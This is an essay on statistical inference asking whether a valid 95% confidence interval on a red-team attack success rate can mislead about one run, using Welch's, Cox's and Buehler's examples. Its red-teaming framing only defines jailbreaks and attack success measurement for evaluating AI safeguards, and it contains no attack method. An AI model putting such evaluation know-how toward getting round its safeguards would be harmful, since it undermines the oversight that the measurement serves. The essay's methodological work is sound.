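# Can a 95% confidence interval on a red-team success rate mislead about one evaluation run?

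## What does a 95% interval on a red-team success rate promise?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out where its safeguards fail. Testers, or AI models they use, send it prompts designed to draw out behaviour that its developer forbids, such as helping with a crime or disclosing private data. Red teaming traditionally produced a list of weaknesses, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards numbers, above all the attack success rate, which is the fraction of attacks that succeeded. Many reports now also give a 95% confidence interval, a range computed from the results that allows for chance. The 95% has an exact meaning, but it describes the method of computing the range, not the single range that a reader sees in one report.

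### The run and the rate behind it

A *run* is one completed red-team evaluation, consisting of a finite list of *attempts*. In each attempt, a tester sends a prompt, the system replies, and a *judge* scores the reply as a success or a failure for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a program that searches the reply for certain phrases, or another language model. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, used a jury of three models. An attacking model wrote a question about a source passage, sometimes including a false premise, and the attempt succeeded if at least two jurors labelled the system's answer unfaithful to the passage.

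The *observed success rate*, $\hat p = s/n$, is the number of successes $s$ divided by the number of scored attempts $n$. With 20 successes in 100 attempts, it is 20%. This figure describes what the judge recorded, so it has no uncertainty.

Uncertainty arises when someone uses the 20% to draw conclusions about attempts that nobody made. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a system's refusals) that succeed 65% and 40% of the time against the same system. The first clearly did better in the test, but the claim that it is the better jailbreak concerns success probabilities that the observed rates only estimate. Such a probability is the *target rate*. To define it, Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a criterion of success, a distribution from which the harmful requests come, and the conditions under which the attacker works. If an evaluator leaves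 these vague, there is no definite number for an interval to contain.

Even when the prompts are known, an interval can describe the success rate on those prompts or on the wider population of similar prompts. *New Report* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this distinction for benchmarks, separating a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Intervals for the broader accuracy are wider because they also account for which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. If a red-team report gives a rate and an interval without naming the population, readers have to guess which one the interval covers.

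The simplest model of a run treats attempts like tosses of a biased coin. Each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability $p$, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. Real runs often violate these assumptions, for instance when testers try one prompt several times. The model is still the right place to start, because the difficulty with single intervals arises even when the assumptions hold.

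### The procedure and the interval

A *confidence procedure* is a rule, settled before the run, that turns any possible set of results into an interval. Its *coverage* is the long-run share of repetitions in which the interval contains the target, and its *nominal level* is the coverage that its users advertise, usually 95%. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who laid the theory's foundations in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), asked for two functions of the data, a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$, such that

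$$P\{L(X) \le \theta \le U(X) \mid \theta\} = 0.95 \quad \text{for every possible } \theta,$$

where $X$ stands for the data before anyone has seen them and $\theta$ for the unknown quantity, here the target rate. (Neyman's usual figure was 0.99.) The target stays put in this formula and the limits vary, because another run would have produced other results. Since the equation has to hold whatever the target is, nobody needs an opinion about the target in advance.

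Neyman then told the working statistician to perform the experiment, compute the limits, and state that the true value lies between them. Someone who always does this with 95% limits will, in the long run, make a true statement about 95 times in 100. The experiments need not be alike. Each can have its own unknown and its own probability law, and the share of true statements will still approach 95%, as long as the limits are correct for each problem. This matters for red teaming because hardly anyone will repeat one evaluation a thousand times on the same frozen model. The 95% can instead describe how often an evaluator's intervals contain the true value, over many systems and many years.

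Even if 95% of intervals contain the true value, it does not follow that any one of them has a 95% probability of containing it. Neyman considered a sample that had already been drawn and had given limits of 1 and 2. He asked whether the true value could then be said to lie between 1 and 2 with the advertised probability, and wrote, "The answer is obviously in the negative." The true value is a constant, so the probability that it lies between those limits is either one or zero. He compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance, who knows how often the bank will win over a long series of games but cannot tell how the gamblers have bet by seeing where the roulette ball has stopped. He went further in a 1941 passage quoted in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015), saying that the statistician should "decide to behave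 as if we actually knew" that the true value was inside the interval, and that this decision involves no belief about the value.

An absurd example shows how a 95% probability can apply before a run but not after it. An evaluator could ignore the attempts and spin a wheel with twenty equal sectors, reporting an interval from 0% to 100% on nineteen of them and an empty interval on the other. This procedure has exactly 95% coverage for every target. Before the spin, there is a 95% probability that the reported interval will contain the target rate. Afterward, anyone can see whether it does. Morey and colleagues make the same point with a 50% version. With ordinary procedures, the result is seldom so obvious, which is why people easily apply the procedure's 95% to the particular interval it produced.

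In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) note that researchers use "confidence interval" for both the random interval and its realised value, and they warn that coverage is not defined for a single realisation. Yet in the same section they introduce intervals as giving a range "likely to contain the true population performance", which is close to one of the three common misreadings that Morey and colleagues identify.

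Not every statistician accepts Neyman's prohibition. Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, starts with a patient who has tested positive for influenza. She either has the disease or doesn't, but her doctor still sensibly works with a probability of 81%. Lee argues that one can likewise attach 95% to a finished interval, provided one regards it as simply one of the many that the procedure could have produced. The analogy is weaker than it looks because the doctor's 81% depends on a prevalence, the 10% of such patients who have influenza, and Neyman designed his theory to work without any equivalent of prevalence for the target.

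Lee also allows that a probability other than the stated one may be more apt when the results give some clue to whether the interval contains the true value. One of the problem cases Lee cites is an interval for uniform observations that B. L. Welch published in 1939. So even on Lee's permissive view, 95% fairly describes a single run only if nothing visible in that run marks its interval as more or less likely than the others to contain the true value.

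### Two formulas for a success rate

The familiar formula is the Wald interval,

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a nominal 95%. The square root estimates the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the target rate, and it does so by putting the observed rate where the unknown target belongs. For 20 successes in 100 attempts the standard error comes to 4 percentage points and the interval runs from 12.2% to 27.8%.

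That substitution works badly when the rate is near 0% or 100%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that the Wald interval shrinks to zero width when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If all of 100 attacks failed, the interval would run from 0% to 0%, wrongly suggesting that the run had proved the system invulnerable.

Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 avoids the substitution. It keeps every candidate value $p$ for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it computes the standard error from the candidate itself. Its endpoints therefore solve an equation that *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, sets out in its section on attack success:

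$$(\hat p - p)^2 = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{n}.$$

This is a quadratic in $p$, and its roots are

$$\frac{s + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{n\,\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/4}.$$

For 20 successes in 100 attempts, the quadratic is $1.0384p^2 - 0.4384p + 0.04 = 0$. Its roots are 0.133 and 0.289, so the Wilson interval is 13.3% to 28.9%. The centre, 21.1%, is slightly above the observed 20% because the formula pulls it towards one half. The upper end can be checked directly, since if the target were 28.9%, the standard error would be about 4.5 points and the observed 20% would be 1.96 standard errors below the target. For 0 successes in 100, the interval is 0% to 3.7%, which is a much more sensible way to report a hundred failed attacks.

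Neither formula gives exactly 95% coverage for every target, because a count out of 100 can take only 101 values and each formula can therefore produce only 101 intervals. The actual coverage can be calculated from binomial probabilities. When the target is 20%, the Wilson interval contains it if the count is between 13 and 27, which happens in 94.1% of runs; Wald coverage is 93.3%. When the target is 2%, Wilson coverage is 94.9%, but Wald coverage drops to about 87%, mainly because 13 runs in 100 produce no successes and therefore a zero-width interval. *Cortex* correctly calls the coverage "approximate, not exact", and adds that correlated attempts and dissimilar cases make the approximation less reliable.

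### How red-team papers use the intervals

A draft from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors with benchmark scores, according to the trade outlet Executive Gov. Many safety papers from 2026 already report intervals. *AgentCIScope* (2026) gives a Wilson interval for every rate at which AI agents leaked information over its 936 tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson rather than Wald intervals because its groups of tasks are fairly small and many of its rates are close to zero. Alotaibi and colleagues found that their most effective kind of prompt succeeded 7.90% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B, with a Wilson interval of 7.10% to 8.78%.

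Papers are less uniform in how they interpret such an interval. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, computes Wilson intervals from 5,000 scored pairs (1,000 prompts, each with five random seeds) and explains that the factor 1.96 is chosen so that the interval covers the true proportion "with probability 0.95". If the pairs are independent, this is approximately right as a description of the procedure before the data are collected. But a reader could also apply the wording to the finished intervals, which Neyman would have rejected.

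Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, used the bootstrap, which needs no formula for the standard error. They resampled a run's test cases with replacement 10,000 times, recomputed the success rate each time, and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. They resampled whole cases rather than single queries because queries from the same case may not be independent. For one attack on Claude Sonnet 5, the observed rate was 20.4% and the interval was 15.3% to 25.8%.

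They are careful to say that the intervals describe variability across benchmark cases and are not formal tests between models. But they also infer, because most of the intervals are narrow, that a handful of cases does not dominate the results. That may well be correct here, but the inference assumes that an interval's width reflects how much information the run's data contain, which a coverage guarantee does not establish.

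The interval doesn't account for some errors. In tests by Alotaibi and colleagues, one judge's verdicts on Llama-3.1-70B's answers gave a success rate of 0.15% (interval 0.09% to 0.24%), while another's gave 18.72% (interval 18.03% to 19.42%). The intervals don't overlap, so at most one can contain the target rate. Both account for sampling variation, but not for the judge's mistakes.

### What could mislead about one run

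A bad judge, repeated prompts or a hand-picked result can make the advertised 95% false, but an interval can also mislead when its 95% is true. Even if the run with 20 successes in 100 attempts had a faultless judge, independent attempts, a clearly stated population and a procedure with the coverage it advertises, readers could still misinterpret its interval of 13.3% to 28.9%. They can see the count for themselves, but they might be misled into thinking that the target rate very probably lies in that range, and that the width of about 16 points measures how much these hundred attempts revealed.

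Coverage is an average over all the runs to which the procedure might be applied. With 95% coverage, the interval can still contain the target nearly always in one recognisable kind of run and miss it often in another. It can also be wide when the run in fact determined the target closely. The question is whether a red-team run can have a visible feature that shows which kind it is. If it can, 95% may be correct as an average but wrong for that run.

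## How can a valid interval mislead in Welch's example?

In *On Confidence Limits and Sufficiency, with Particular Reference to Parameters of Location* (1939), the British statistician B. L. Welch considered how to estimate the centre of a range from observations equally likely to fall anywhere in it. The problem is unrelated to success rates, but in it a visible feature of the data does separate good intervals from bad ones. With only two observations, school geometry is enough to calculate any interval's exact coverage, both over all samples and over samples that resemble the one observed.

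### Two observations and the distance between them

Suppose an instrument measures an unknown quantity $\theta$ with an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\tfrac12$ and $+\tfrac12$. Two independent measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are then uniform between $\theta-\tfrac12$ and $\theta+\tfrac12$. Call their mean $m$ and the distance between them $R$.

Since no measurement can be more than half a unit from $\theta$, $\theta$ can't be more than half a unit from either measurement. The larger measurement is $m+R/2$, so $\theta$ is at least $m+R/2-\tfrac12$. The smaller is $m-R/2$, so $\theta$ is at most $m-R/2+\tfrac12$. Together these limits give

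$$|\theta-m|\le\frac{1-R}{2}.$$

The further apart the measurements are, the more closely they determine $\theta$. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a survey of Bayesian statistics, gives the extreme case of measurements of 2 and 1. Only $\theta=1.5$ is within half a unit of both, so these two noisy measurements determine $\theta$ exactly. If both measurements had been 1.5, their mean would have been the same, but $\theta$ could have been anywhere from 1 to 2.

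$R$ alone carries no information about $\theta$. If $\theta$ were 100 units higher, both measurements would shift up by 100 and the distance between them would not change. Statisticians call such a quantity *ancillary*, meaning that its probability distribution does not depend on $\theta$. Someone who learned only that $R=0.9$ would have no idea where $\theta$ was, but would know that the mean of the two measurements was within 0.05 of it.

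We can plot each sample as a point whose coordinates are the two measurements. The points are spread evenly over a unit square centred at $(\theta,\theta)$. Samples with the same distance $R$ between the measurements lie on two lines parallel to the diagonal $x_1=x_2$. Along either line, the mean is equally likely to fall anywhere from $(1-R)/2$ below $\theta$ to $(1-R)/2$ above it. Samples with $R$ greater than some value $r$ fill two corner triangles with a combined area of $(1-r)^2$, so $R$ is above 0.5 in a quarter of samples and above 0.9 in one in a hundred.

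### A 95% interval of fixed width

The most familiar kind of interval is the mean plus or minus a fixed margin $c$. It contains $\theta$ whenever the mean is within $c$ of $\theta$. In the square, the samples whose mean is more than $c$ too high fill a corner triangle with two sides of length $1-2c$, and those whose mean is more than $c$ too low fill the opposite corner. Their combined area is $(1-2c)^2$. For 95% coverage it has to equal 0.05:

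$$(1-2c)^2=0.05,\qquad c=\frac{1-\sqrt{0.05}}{2}\approx0.388.$$

The interval $m\pm0.388$ meets Neyman's definition exactly, with no approximation and no violated assumption.

Now consider only the samples with one particular $R$. Their means are uniform over a range of length $1-R$ around $\theta$, and the interval contains $\theta$ when the mean falls in the middle 0.776 of that range. Hence

$$P(\text{interval contains }\theta\mid R)=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{0.776}{1-R}\right\}.$$

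This is the *conditional coverage*, the coverage among repetitions that share the observed value of $R$. It is about 78% when the measurements coincide, rises with the distance between them, and reaches 100% at $R=0.224$. In 1,000 samples, about 603 have a distance above 0.224, and all of their intervals contain $\theta$. Of the other 397 intervals, about 347 contain $\theta$ and 50 don't. In total, about 950 intervals contain $\theta$, which matches the stated 95%. But all 50 errors come from samples in which the measurements were close together, and the error rate among those samples is nearly 13%.

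Suppose the measurements are 2.50 and 2.52. Then $\theta$ could be anywhere from 2.02 to 3.00, although many people would take measurements that agree so closely to be precise. The fixed-width interval runs from 2.12 to 2.90. It leaves out about a tenth of a unit at each end of the possible range, although values there fit the measurements exactly as well as values in the middle. Among samples whose two measurements are 0.02 apart, 79% of the intervals contain $\theta$.

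Measurements of 2.05 and 2.95 lead to the opposite problem. Here $R=0.9$, and $\theta$ must be between 2.45 and 2.55. The fixed-width interval runs from 2.11 to 2.89, and the measurements rule out 87% of it. Because it covers the whole possible range, it certainly contains $\theta$, but it is still labeled a 95% interval.

An analyst could trim the impossible values from the interval, and Morey and colleagues note that frequentists typically would. Trimming removes the excess width for the sample of 2.05 and 2.95, but it doesn't change the interval for the sample of 2.50 and 2.52, because all the values in that interval are possible. Coverage still varies from 78% to 100%.

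### An interval that depends on the distance

The remedy is to choose the margin after looking at $R$. For a given distance, the mean is uniform within $(1-R)/2$ of $\theta$, so 95% of such samples have a mean within 95% of that distance. The interval is

$$m\pm0.95\times\frac{1-R}{2}=m\pm0.475(1-R).$$

Among samples with the same distance $R$, the interval's coverage is its full length, $0.95(1-R)$, divided by the length of the range over which the mean varies, $1-R$. This equals 0.95 for every $R$ below 1, so coverage is also 95% over all samples.

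This *conditional interval* runs from 2.04 to 2.98 for the measurements 2.50 and 2.52, and from 2.4525 to 2.5475 for 2.05 and 2.95. It is narrower when the measurements rule out more values of $\theta$. *The Bayesian Way* notes that in this problem conditioning on the distance agrees with an objective Bayesian analysis that treats all values of $\theta$ alike before seeing the data.

The conditional interval is also shorter on average than the untrimmed fixed-width one, with a mean length of 0.633 against 0.776. Other valid 95% procedures do slightly better on average, but they do so by performing much worse on some samples than on others.

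### The intervals that win on average

Statisticians often choose between valid procedures by *power*, which here means how often the intervals exclude false values of $\theta$, or by average length. In *Ancillaries and Conditional Inference*, Fraser (2004) derived the best procedure for Welch's example under each criterion. Fraser's illustration uses 75% intervals, but the same formulas give 95% intervals.

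For the most powerful interval, a likelihood-ratio argument leads to a threshold $k=\sqrt{0.05/2}\approx0.158$ and to the rule

$$m\pm\begin{cases}\dfrac{1-R}{2}, & R>k,\\[2mm] \dfrac{1+R}{2}-k, & R\le k.\end{cases}$$

When the distance between the measurements is above 0.158, which happens in 71% of samples, the interval is the whole possible range and always contains $\theta$. Below 0.158, the interval gets shorter as the measurements get closer together, even though the data become less informative. When the measurements coincide, the possible range is one unit long and the interval covers only the middle 0.684 of it, so its coverage is about 68%.

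The 95% interval with the shortest average length is even stranger. When the measurements are a distance $R$ apart, an interval needs a length of $1-R$ to be certain of containing $\theta$, so certainty requires a shorter interval when the measurements are farther apart. The procedure therefore reports the whole possible range for the 95% of samples with the largest distances, those with $R$ above 0.025, and an empty interval for the other 5%. The measurements 2.50 and 2.52, for example, give an empty interval.

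| 95% interval | Length at R = 0 | Length at R = 0.9 | Coverage at R = 0 | Coverage at R = 0.9 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 0.776 | 0.776 | 78% | 100% | 0.776 |
| Conditional | 0.950 | 0.095 | 95% | 95% | 0.633 |
| Most powerful | 0.684 | 0.100 | 68% | 100% | 0.619 |
| Shortest on average | empty | 0.100 | 0% | 100% | 0.617 |

All four procedures have exactly 95% coverage, so the coverage guarantee can't make one more suitable than another for a particular sample.

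The shortest interval's average length is only about 2.5% less than the conditional interval's, and the shortest interval is empty in one sample out of twenty. The gain in power is also small. The most powerful interval excludes a false value half a unit from $\theta$ in 77.5% of samples, and the conditional interval excludes it in 76.9%.

### Welch's conclusion and Fraser's

Welch nevertheless argued against conditioning because it gives less power over the whole set of possible samples, according to *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (Cousins, 2018), a course for particle physicists. Morey and colleagues quote Welch's remark that the interval which follows the distance is "not the best way of constructing confidence limits".

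The argument makes sense for someone who wants what Neyman wanted, a rule that performs well in the long run. Such a person has no special interest in how well the rule did on samples with $R=0.02$. Conditional intervals also lose power, slightly at the 95% level and more at lower nominal levels. At the 50% level, 33% of conditional intervals include a false value a quarter of a unit from $\theta$, compared with 25% of the most powerful intervals.

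Whether the fixed-width or the conditional interval is shorter on average also depends on the nominal level. Cousins compares the fixed-width interval $m\pm0.22$ with the conditional interval $m\pm0.34(1-R)$ at the 68% level and notes that the fixed-width interval has more power. It is also slightly shorter on average at that level. Above 75%, the conditional interval is shorter on average unless the analyst trims the fixed-width one. The usual fixed-width 95% interval therefore can't be defended as more efficient than the conditional interval, although the most powerful interval still can.

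Fraser took the same calculations as evidence against judging intervals by their average performance. He imagined a consultant who advertises 95% intervals that are shorter on average than a competitor's. The consultant could do this by giving clients with accurate instruments slightly longer intervals than they need, and clients with poor instruments intervals that are much too short. Across all clients, 95% of the intervals would still contain the true value. Fraser doubted anyone would do this openly, but pointed out that optimising an average does it automatically. The clients with poor instruments correspond to the samples in Welch's example whose measurements nearly coincide.

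Such a client seems to gain little from knowing that the errors balance out over all clients. Cousins reports that most modern writers use Welch's example as an "obvious" argument for conditioning, except in industrial settings, where people sample repeatedly and care little about any single result. Both sides therefore accept the arithmetic and disagree largely about what an interval is for. If its purpose is to show a reader what one sample reveals about $\theta$, a procedure that returns an empty set for some ordinary samples has failed, however short its intervals are on average.

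### The lost submersible

Morey and colleagues retold Welch's problem as a rescue. A ten-metre submersible has lost contact with its support ship, and rescuers have one chance to drop a line near its hatch, which is halfway along the vessel. Two bubbles rise from the submersible, each equally likely to come from any point along its length. The hatch's position is Welch's $\theta$, the bubbles' positions are the two measurements, and ten metres is the unit of length.

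Statisticians on board propose several 50% procedures. One uses the distribution of the mean and gives an interval that extends 1.46 metres either side of the mean. Another gives the interval between the two bubbles, which contains the hatch half the time because each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of it. For two observations, this is also the 50% interval from Student's *t*, the standard method for a mean. The most powerful procedure gives the same interval when the bubbles are less than five metres apart, and otherwise gives the whole range of possible hatch positions. A Bayesian procedure gives the middle half of that range, so it is the 50% version of the conditional interval.

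Two bubbles then appear at 1 and 1.5 metres along a line on the surface, so the hatch could be anywhere from −3.5 to 6 metres. Among repetitions with bubbles half a metre apart, the fixed-margin interval contains the hatch about 31% of the time, the interval between the bubbles about 5%, and the Bayesian interval exactly 50%. If the bubbles had appeared at 0.5 and 9.5 metres instead, the hatch would have to be between 4.5 and 5.5 metres, and every interval except the Bayesian one would be certain to contain it.

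Morey and colleagues use the example to criticise three common readings of a finished interval. One, which they call the "fundamental confidence fallacy", treats the procedure's 50% as the probability that the finished interval contains the hatch, a reading Neyman ruled out. For the bubbles at 1 and 1.5, it leads to a contradiction. The interval between the bubbles lies inside the fixed-margin interval, which runs from about −0.21 to 2.71. If each had a 50% probability of containing the hatch, there would be zero probability that the hatch was in the 1.2 metres on either side that belong only to the longer interval. Yet the hatch could just as well be there as between the bubbles.

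The "precision fallacy" is to take a narrow interval as a sign of precise knowledge. The fixed-margin interval has the same width for every pair of bubbles, so its width gives no information about precision. The interval between the bubbles is worse, because it is narrowest when the rescuers know least. The most powerful procedure gives the same interval, from 1 to 1.5 metres, for bubbles at 1 and 1.5 and for bubbles at −3.5 and 6. The hatch is certainly in that interval when the bubbles are at −3.5 and 6, but when bubbles are only half a metre apart, the procedure's intervals contain the hatch about 5% of the time in the long run. Anyone who saw only the interval and its 50% label could not tell these cases apart.

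A valid interval can also leave out values that are as plausible as the ones it contains. For the bubbles at 1 and 1.5, every hatch position from −3.5 to 6 fits the evidence equally well, but the interval between the bubbles leaves out about 95% of those positions. Morey and colleagues use the term "likelihood fallacy" for the belief that an interval contains the likely values and leaves out the unlikely ones.

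### Is the example too artificial?

*Statistics Wars and Submarines*, a 2018 Replication Index blog post, objects that the bounded, uniform distribution in the submersible example corresponds to no real problem of interval estimation, and that researchers don't normally use 50% intervals. It also points out that all the proposed intervals have the same centre. The rescuers should therefore drop the line midway between the bubbles whichever interval they use.

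The complaint about using a 50% interval is partly right, because the shortfall in coverage is smaller at the 95% level. The fixed 95% margin is 3.88 metres, and its conditional coverage for bubbles half a metre apart is 82%, compared with 31% for the 50% interval. But 82% is still below the stated 95%. The blog post misses this because it calculates a 95% margin of 25.92 metres, far longer than the submersible, and concludes that the interval covers every possible position. That calculation multiplies the known standard error by 12.71, a factor from Student's *t* that allows for estimating the spread from two observations. The spread doesn't need to be estimated here, because the vessel's length determines it.

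The point about the common centre is correct for a crew with one line and no other decision to make, but it would matter less if the rescuers could wait for another bubble. If the bubbles are nine metres apart, a line dropped at the midpoint lands within half a metre of the hatch, and the rescuers should drop it at once. If the bubbles are half a metre apart, the line could land as far as 4.75 metres away. People consult an interval as well as an estimate when they want to know how far off the estimate might be.

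Replication Index also defends applying the long-run rate to an individual case "without any other relevant information", which is much the same condition as Lee's. The rescuers don't meet that condition, because they can see the distance between the bubbles.

*Revisiting the Berger location model* (Spanos, 2012) examines a simplified version of Welch's problem devised by the statistician James Berger. Each of two observations is equally likely to be $\theta-1$ or $\theta+1$. If they differ, $\theta$ must be their midpoint; if they agree, the estimate is one less than their common value. The estimate is always right when the observations differ and right half the time when they agree, so it is right in 75% of samples overall. Berger and Robert Wolpert's objection, which was more technical and came before the submersible example, was that it is "rather silly" to report 75% after seeing whether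 the observations differ.

Spanos replied that the example is rigged because the range of possible observations depends on $\theta$, so the data rule out most values of $\theta$ by logic alone. In his view, Berger's figures of 100% and 50% implicitly rely on probabilities for $\theta$, which frequentist theory forbids. He added that Berger's procedure does not follow from any optimality criterion and would not become more precise with more data.

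The charge of smuggling doesn't seem right. Among repeated samples in which the observations agree, half the guesses are correct. Both that figure and the 78% in Welch's example are ordinary long-run frequencies with $\theta$ held fixed. The complaint about optimality doesn't apply to Welch's example either, because two of the worst-behaved intervals above are optimal under standard criteria.

Spanos has a stronger point about the moving range. It produces the most dramatic results, such as certainty about $\theta$ from two measurements, and most models used in practice have no such sharp limits on the possible observations. But the problem can also arise without them. Cousins describes a structurally similar example by Bradley Efron that uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Any observation is possible whatever the centre is, so no value of the centre is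 ever ruled out, but some samples still determine the centre more closely than others. These samples can be identified by a sharper peak in the likelihood, the function that measures how well each candidate value fits the data, much as they can by the distance in Welch's example.

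## When does a valid interval ignore what the data reveal?

The distance between Welch's two observations shows how informative a sample is, but not where the unknown quantity lies. R. A. Fisher, the statistician who introduced such *ancillary* statistics in the 1920s, advised conditioning on them, which means calculating probabilities only over samples that share the observed value of the ancillary. Ghosh, Reid and Fraser (2010), in *Ancillary Statistics*, trace this advice to two related arguments, that some subsets of samples are more relevant than others to the observed data, and that conditioning recovers information that an estimate has lost.

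In Welch's example, the mean of the two measurements loses some information about $\theta$, and adding the distance between them recovers all of it. Statisticians call a summary that keeps all the information about the unknown quantity *sufficient*. Lauritzen (2008), in *Ancillarity and Conditional Inference*, defines an ancillary as a statistic whose distribution does not depend on $\theta$ and that forms a sufficient summary when combined with another statistic.

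### Cox's two instruments

Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, argued for conditioning with an example that has no sharp limits on the data. One of two measuring instruments is chosen at random, with equal chance, and takes a single reading of $\theta$. Both have normally distributed errors with known variances, but one is far more precise. The experimenter knows which instrument took the reading. That fact is ancillary because the chance of getting either instrument does not depend on $\theta$.

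Cox worked with significance tests, and Fraser recast the example as 95% intervals. Suppose the poor instrument's errors have a standard deviation of $100\sigma_0$ and the good one's have a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$. An analyst who conditions on the instrument reports the reading $\pm196\sigma_0$ for the poor one and $\pm1.96\sigma_0$ for the good one. An analyst who wants short intervals on average could report $\pm164\sigma_0$ and $\pm5\sigma_0$ instead. These cover $\theta$ in about 90% of readings from the poor instrument and nearly all readings from the good one, which averages to 95%. The average length falls from $197.96\sigma_0$ to $169\sigma_0$, because adding about $3\sigma_0$ to the good instrument's margin makes up for the coverage lost by taking $32\sigma_0$ off the poor one's.

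Cox accepted such a rule for someone who wanted particular long-run properties, though he doubted that it was sensible to want them. For learning from "the data that we have", he thought the rule "surely no good". The chance that a better instrument might have been used doesn't make a reading from the poor one more accurate. He recommended comparing the data only with possible data that resemble them in every respect that doesn't help to distinguish between values of $\theta$.

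Averaging over the instruments can also hide strong evidence. In Lauritzen's version, the standard deviations are 1 and 10, and the precise instrument gives a reading of 4. If $\theta$ were zero, the probability of a reading above 4 would be 0.003% for that instrument but 17% averaged over both, which is unremarkable.

### A budget of 25 or 400 attempts

A red-team evaluator can be in the same position. Suppose the budget is equally likely to allow 25 or 400 attempts, and the true success rate is near 20%. The number of attempts is ancillary because it depends on the budget, not on the system's weaknesses. The standard error of the observed rate is 8 percentage points in the small run and 2 points in the large one.

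Suppose the evaluator always reports the observed rate plus or minus 13 points. That margin is 1.6 standard errors in a small run and 6.5 in a large one, so by the normal approximation the interval contains the target in about 90% of small runs and practically all large ones, and overall coverage is 95%. The exact binomial coverage for small runs jumps between about 86% and 93% as the target moves from 18% to 22%, because the number of successes must be whole. Five successes in 25 attempts and 80 in 400 would both give a 95% interval from 7% to 33%. The 95% label overstates the reliability of the small run's interval, and the large run's interval is more than three times as wide as 95% coverage requires.

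The fixed margin is also inefficient. Its intervals are always 26 points long. Margins of 15.7 points for small runs and 3.9 points for large ones give 95% coverage for each size, with an average interval length of 19.6 points. An evaluator who cared only about average length would choose margins of roughly 13.8 and 4.8 points, which reduce the average to 18.6 points but give coverage of about 92% for small runs and 98% for large ones.

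Evaluators ordinarily condition on one ancillary feature of a run, the number of attempts. Both the Wald and the Wilson formulas take that number as given. For example, the Wilson interval is 8.9% to 39.1% for 5 successes in 25 attempts and 16.4% to 24.2% for 80 in 400. Cox credits Fisher and the statistician George Barnard with pointing out that a repetition of an experiment might well have a different sample size. Analysts still calculate as if every repetition would have the size they observed, and few people would want them to do otherwise.

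### Relevant subsets and Buehler's bet

In 1959 Robert Buehler proposed a way to detect the same fault when no ancillary is available. Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, describes it as a game between Peter and Paula. Peter announces 95% intervals and has to accept bets against them at the matching odds of 19 to 1. Paula sees the same data and knows no more about the true value, but she can decide after each result whether to bet. A referee who knows the true value settles the bets.

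Suppose Peter uses Fraser's shorter intervals and Paula bets a dollar against each one that comes from the poor instrument. In 100 bets, she wins $19 about ten times and loses $1 about ninety times, for a profit of about $100. Peter's intervals have 95% coverage overall, but he loses money because he offers the same odds on every interval, even though he can also see which instrument took the reading.

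A set of possible outcomes $C$ is a *relevant subset* if conditional coverage within it differs from the nominal level in the same direction, and by at least a fixed amount, whatever the truth. For 95% intervals $I(X)$, there must be some $\varepsilon>0$, the same for all $\theta$, such that either

$$P\{\theta\in I(X)\mid X\in C,\ \theta\}\le 0.95-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\theta,$$

or

$$P\{\theta\in I(X)\mid X\in C,\ \theta\}\ge 0.95+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

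The subset is *negatively biased* if coverage is too low and *positively biased* if it is too high. If coverage is always on the same side of 95% but gets arbitrarily close to it for some values of $\theta$, the subset is only *semirelevant*.

Readings from the poor instrument form a negatively biased relevant subset for Fraser's shorter intervals, with $\varepsilon$ about 0.05. Welch's samples with a distance below 0.224 also form one, since the fixed-width interval covers $\theta$ in about 87% of them. The 25-attempt runs don't quite qualify, because if the target rate were 5%, the 13-point margin would cover it in 99% of those runs and Paula would lose money by betting against them. She could be sure of a profit only if she knew that the target rate was near 20%.

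The bias must have the same direction for every $\theta$, which is also why Paula can't simply condition on everything she sees. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021) point out in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* that coverage given the complete data is either zero or one. For example, every run with exactly 20 successes in 100 attempts has a Wilson interval of 13.3% to 28.9%, which covers a target of 25% but not one of 30%. Since Paula doesn't know the target, she doesn't know which way to bet. A useful subset has to be narrow enough to reflect what the data reveal about reliability, but broad enough that its coverage doesn't depend on the target.

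### Student's *t* and the direction of the error

Fisher believed that the Student's *t* interval was free of such subsets. Casella, in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*, quotes him as saying there was "no possibility of recognizing any subset" of cases with a different probability. In 1963 Buehler and Feddersen found one for the 50% *t* interval from two observations, which is the interval between them. Their subset consists of samples whose mean is close to zero compared with their spread. Within it, the interval contains the true mean at least 51.8% of the time, whatever the true mean and spread are.

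Brown (1967), in *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test*, extended the result to every confidence level and every sample size, and showed that the discrepancy was larger than people had thought. For two observations and a nominal error rate $\alpha$ below two-thirds, a suitable subset has an error rate of at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

For the 50% interval this is one third, so coverage in the subset is at least 67%. For the 95% interval, coverage is at least 97.4%. Samples that meet the condition tend to have a large spread, which makes the *t* interval longer.

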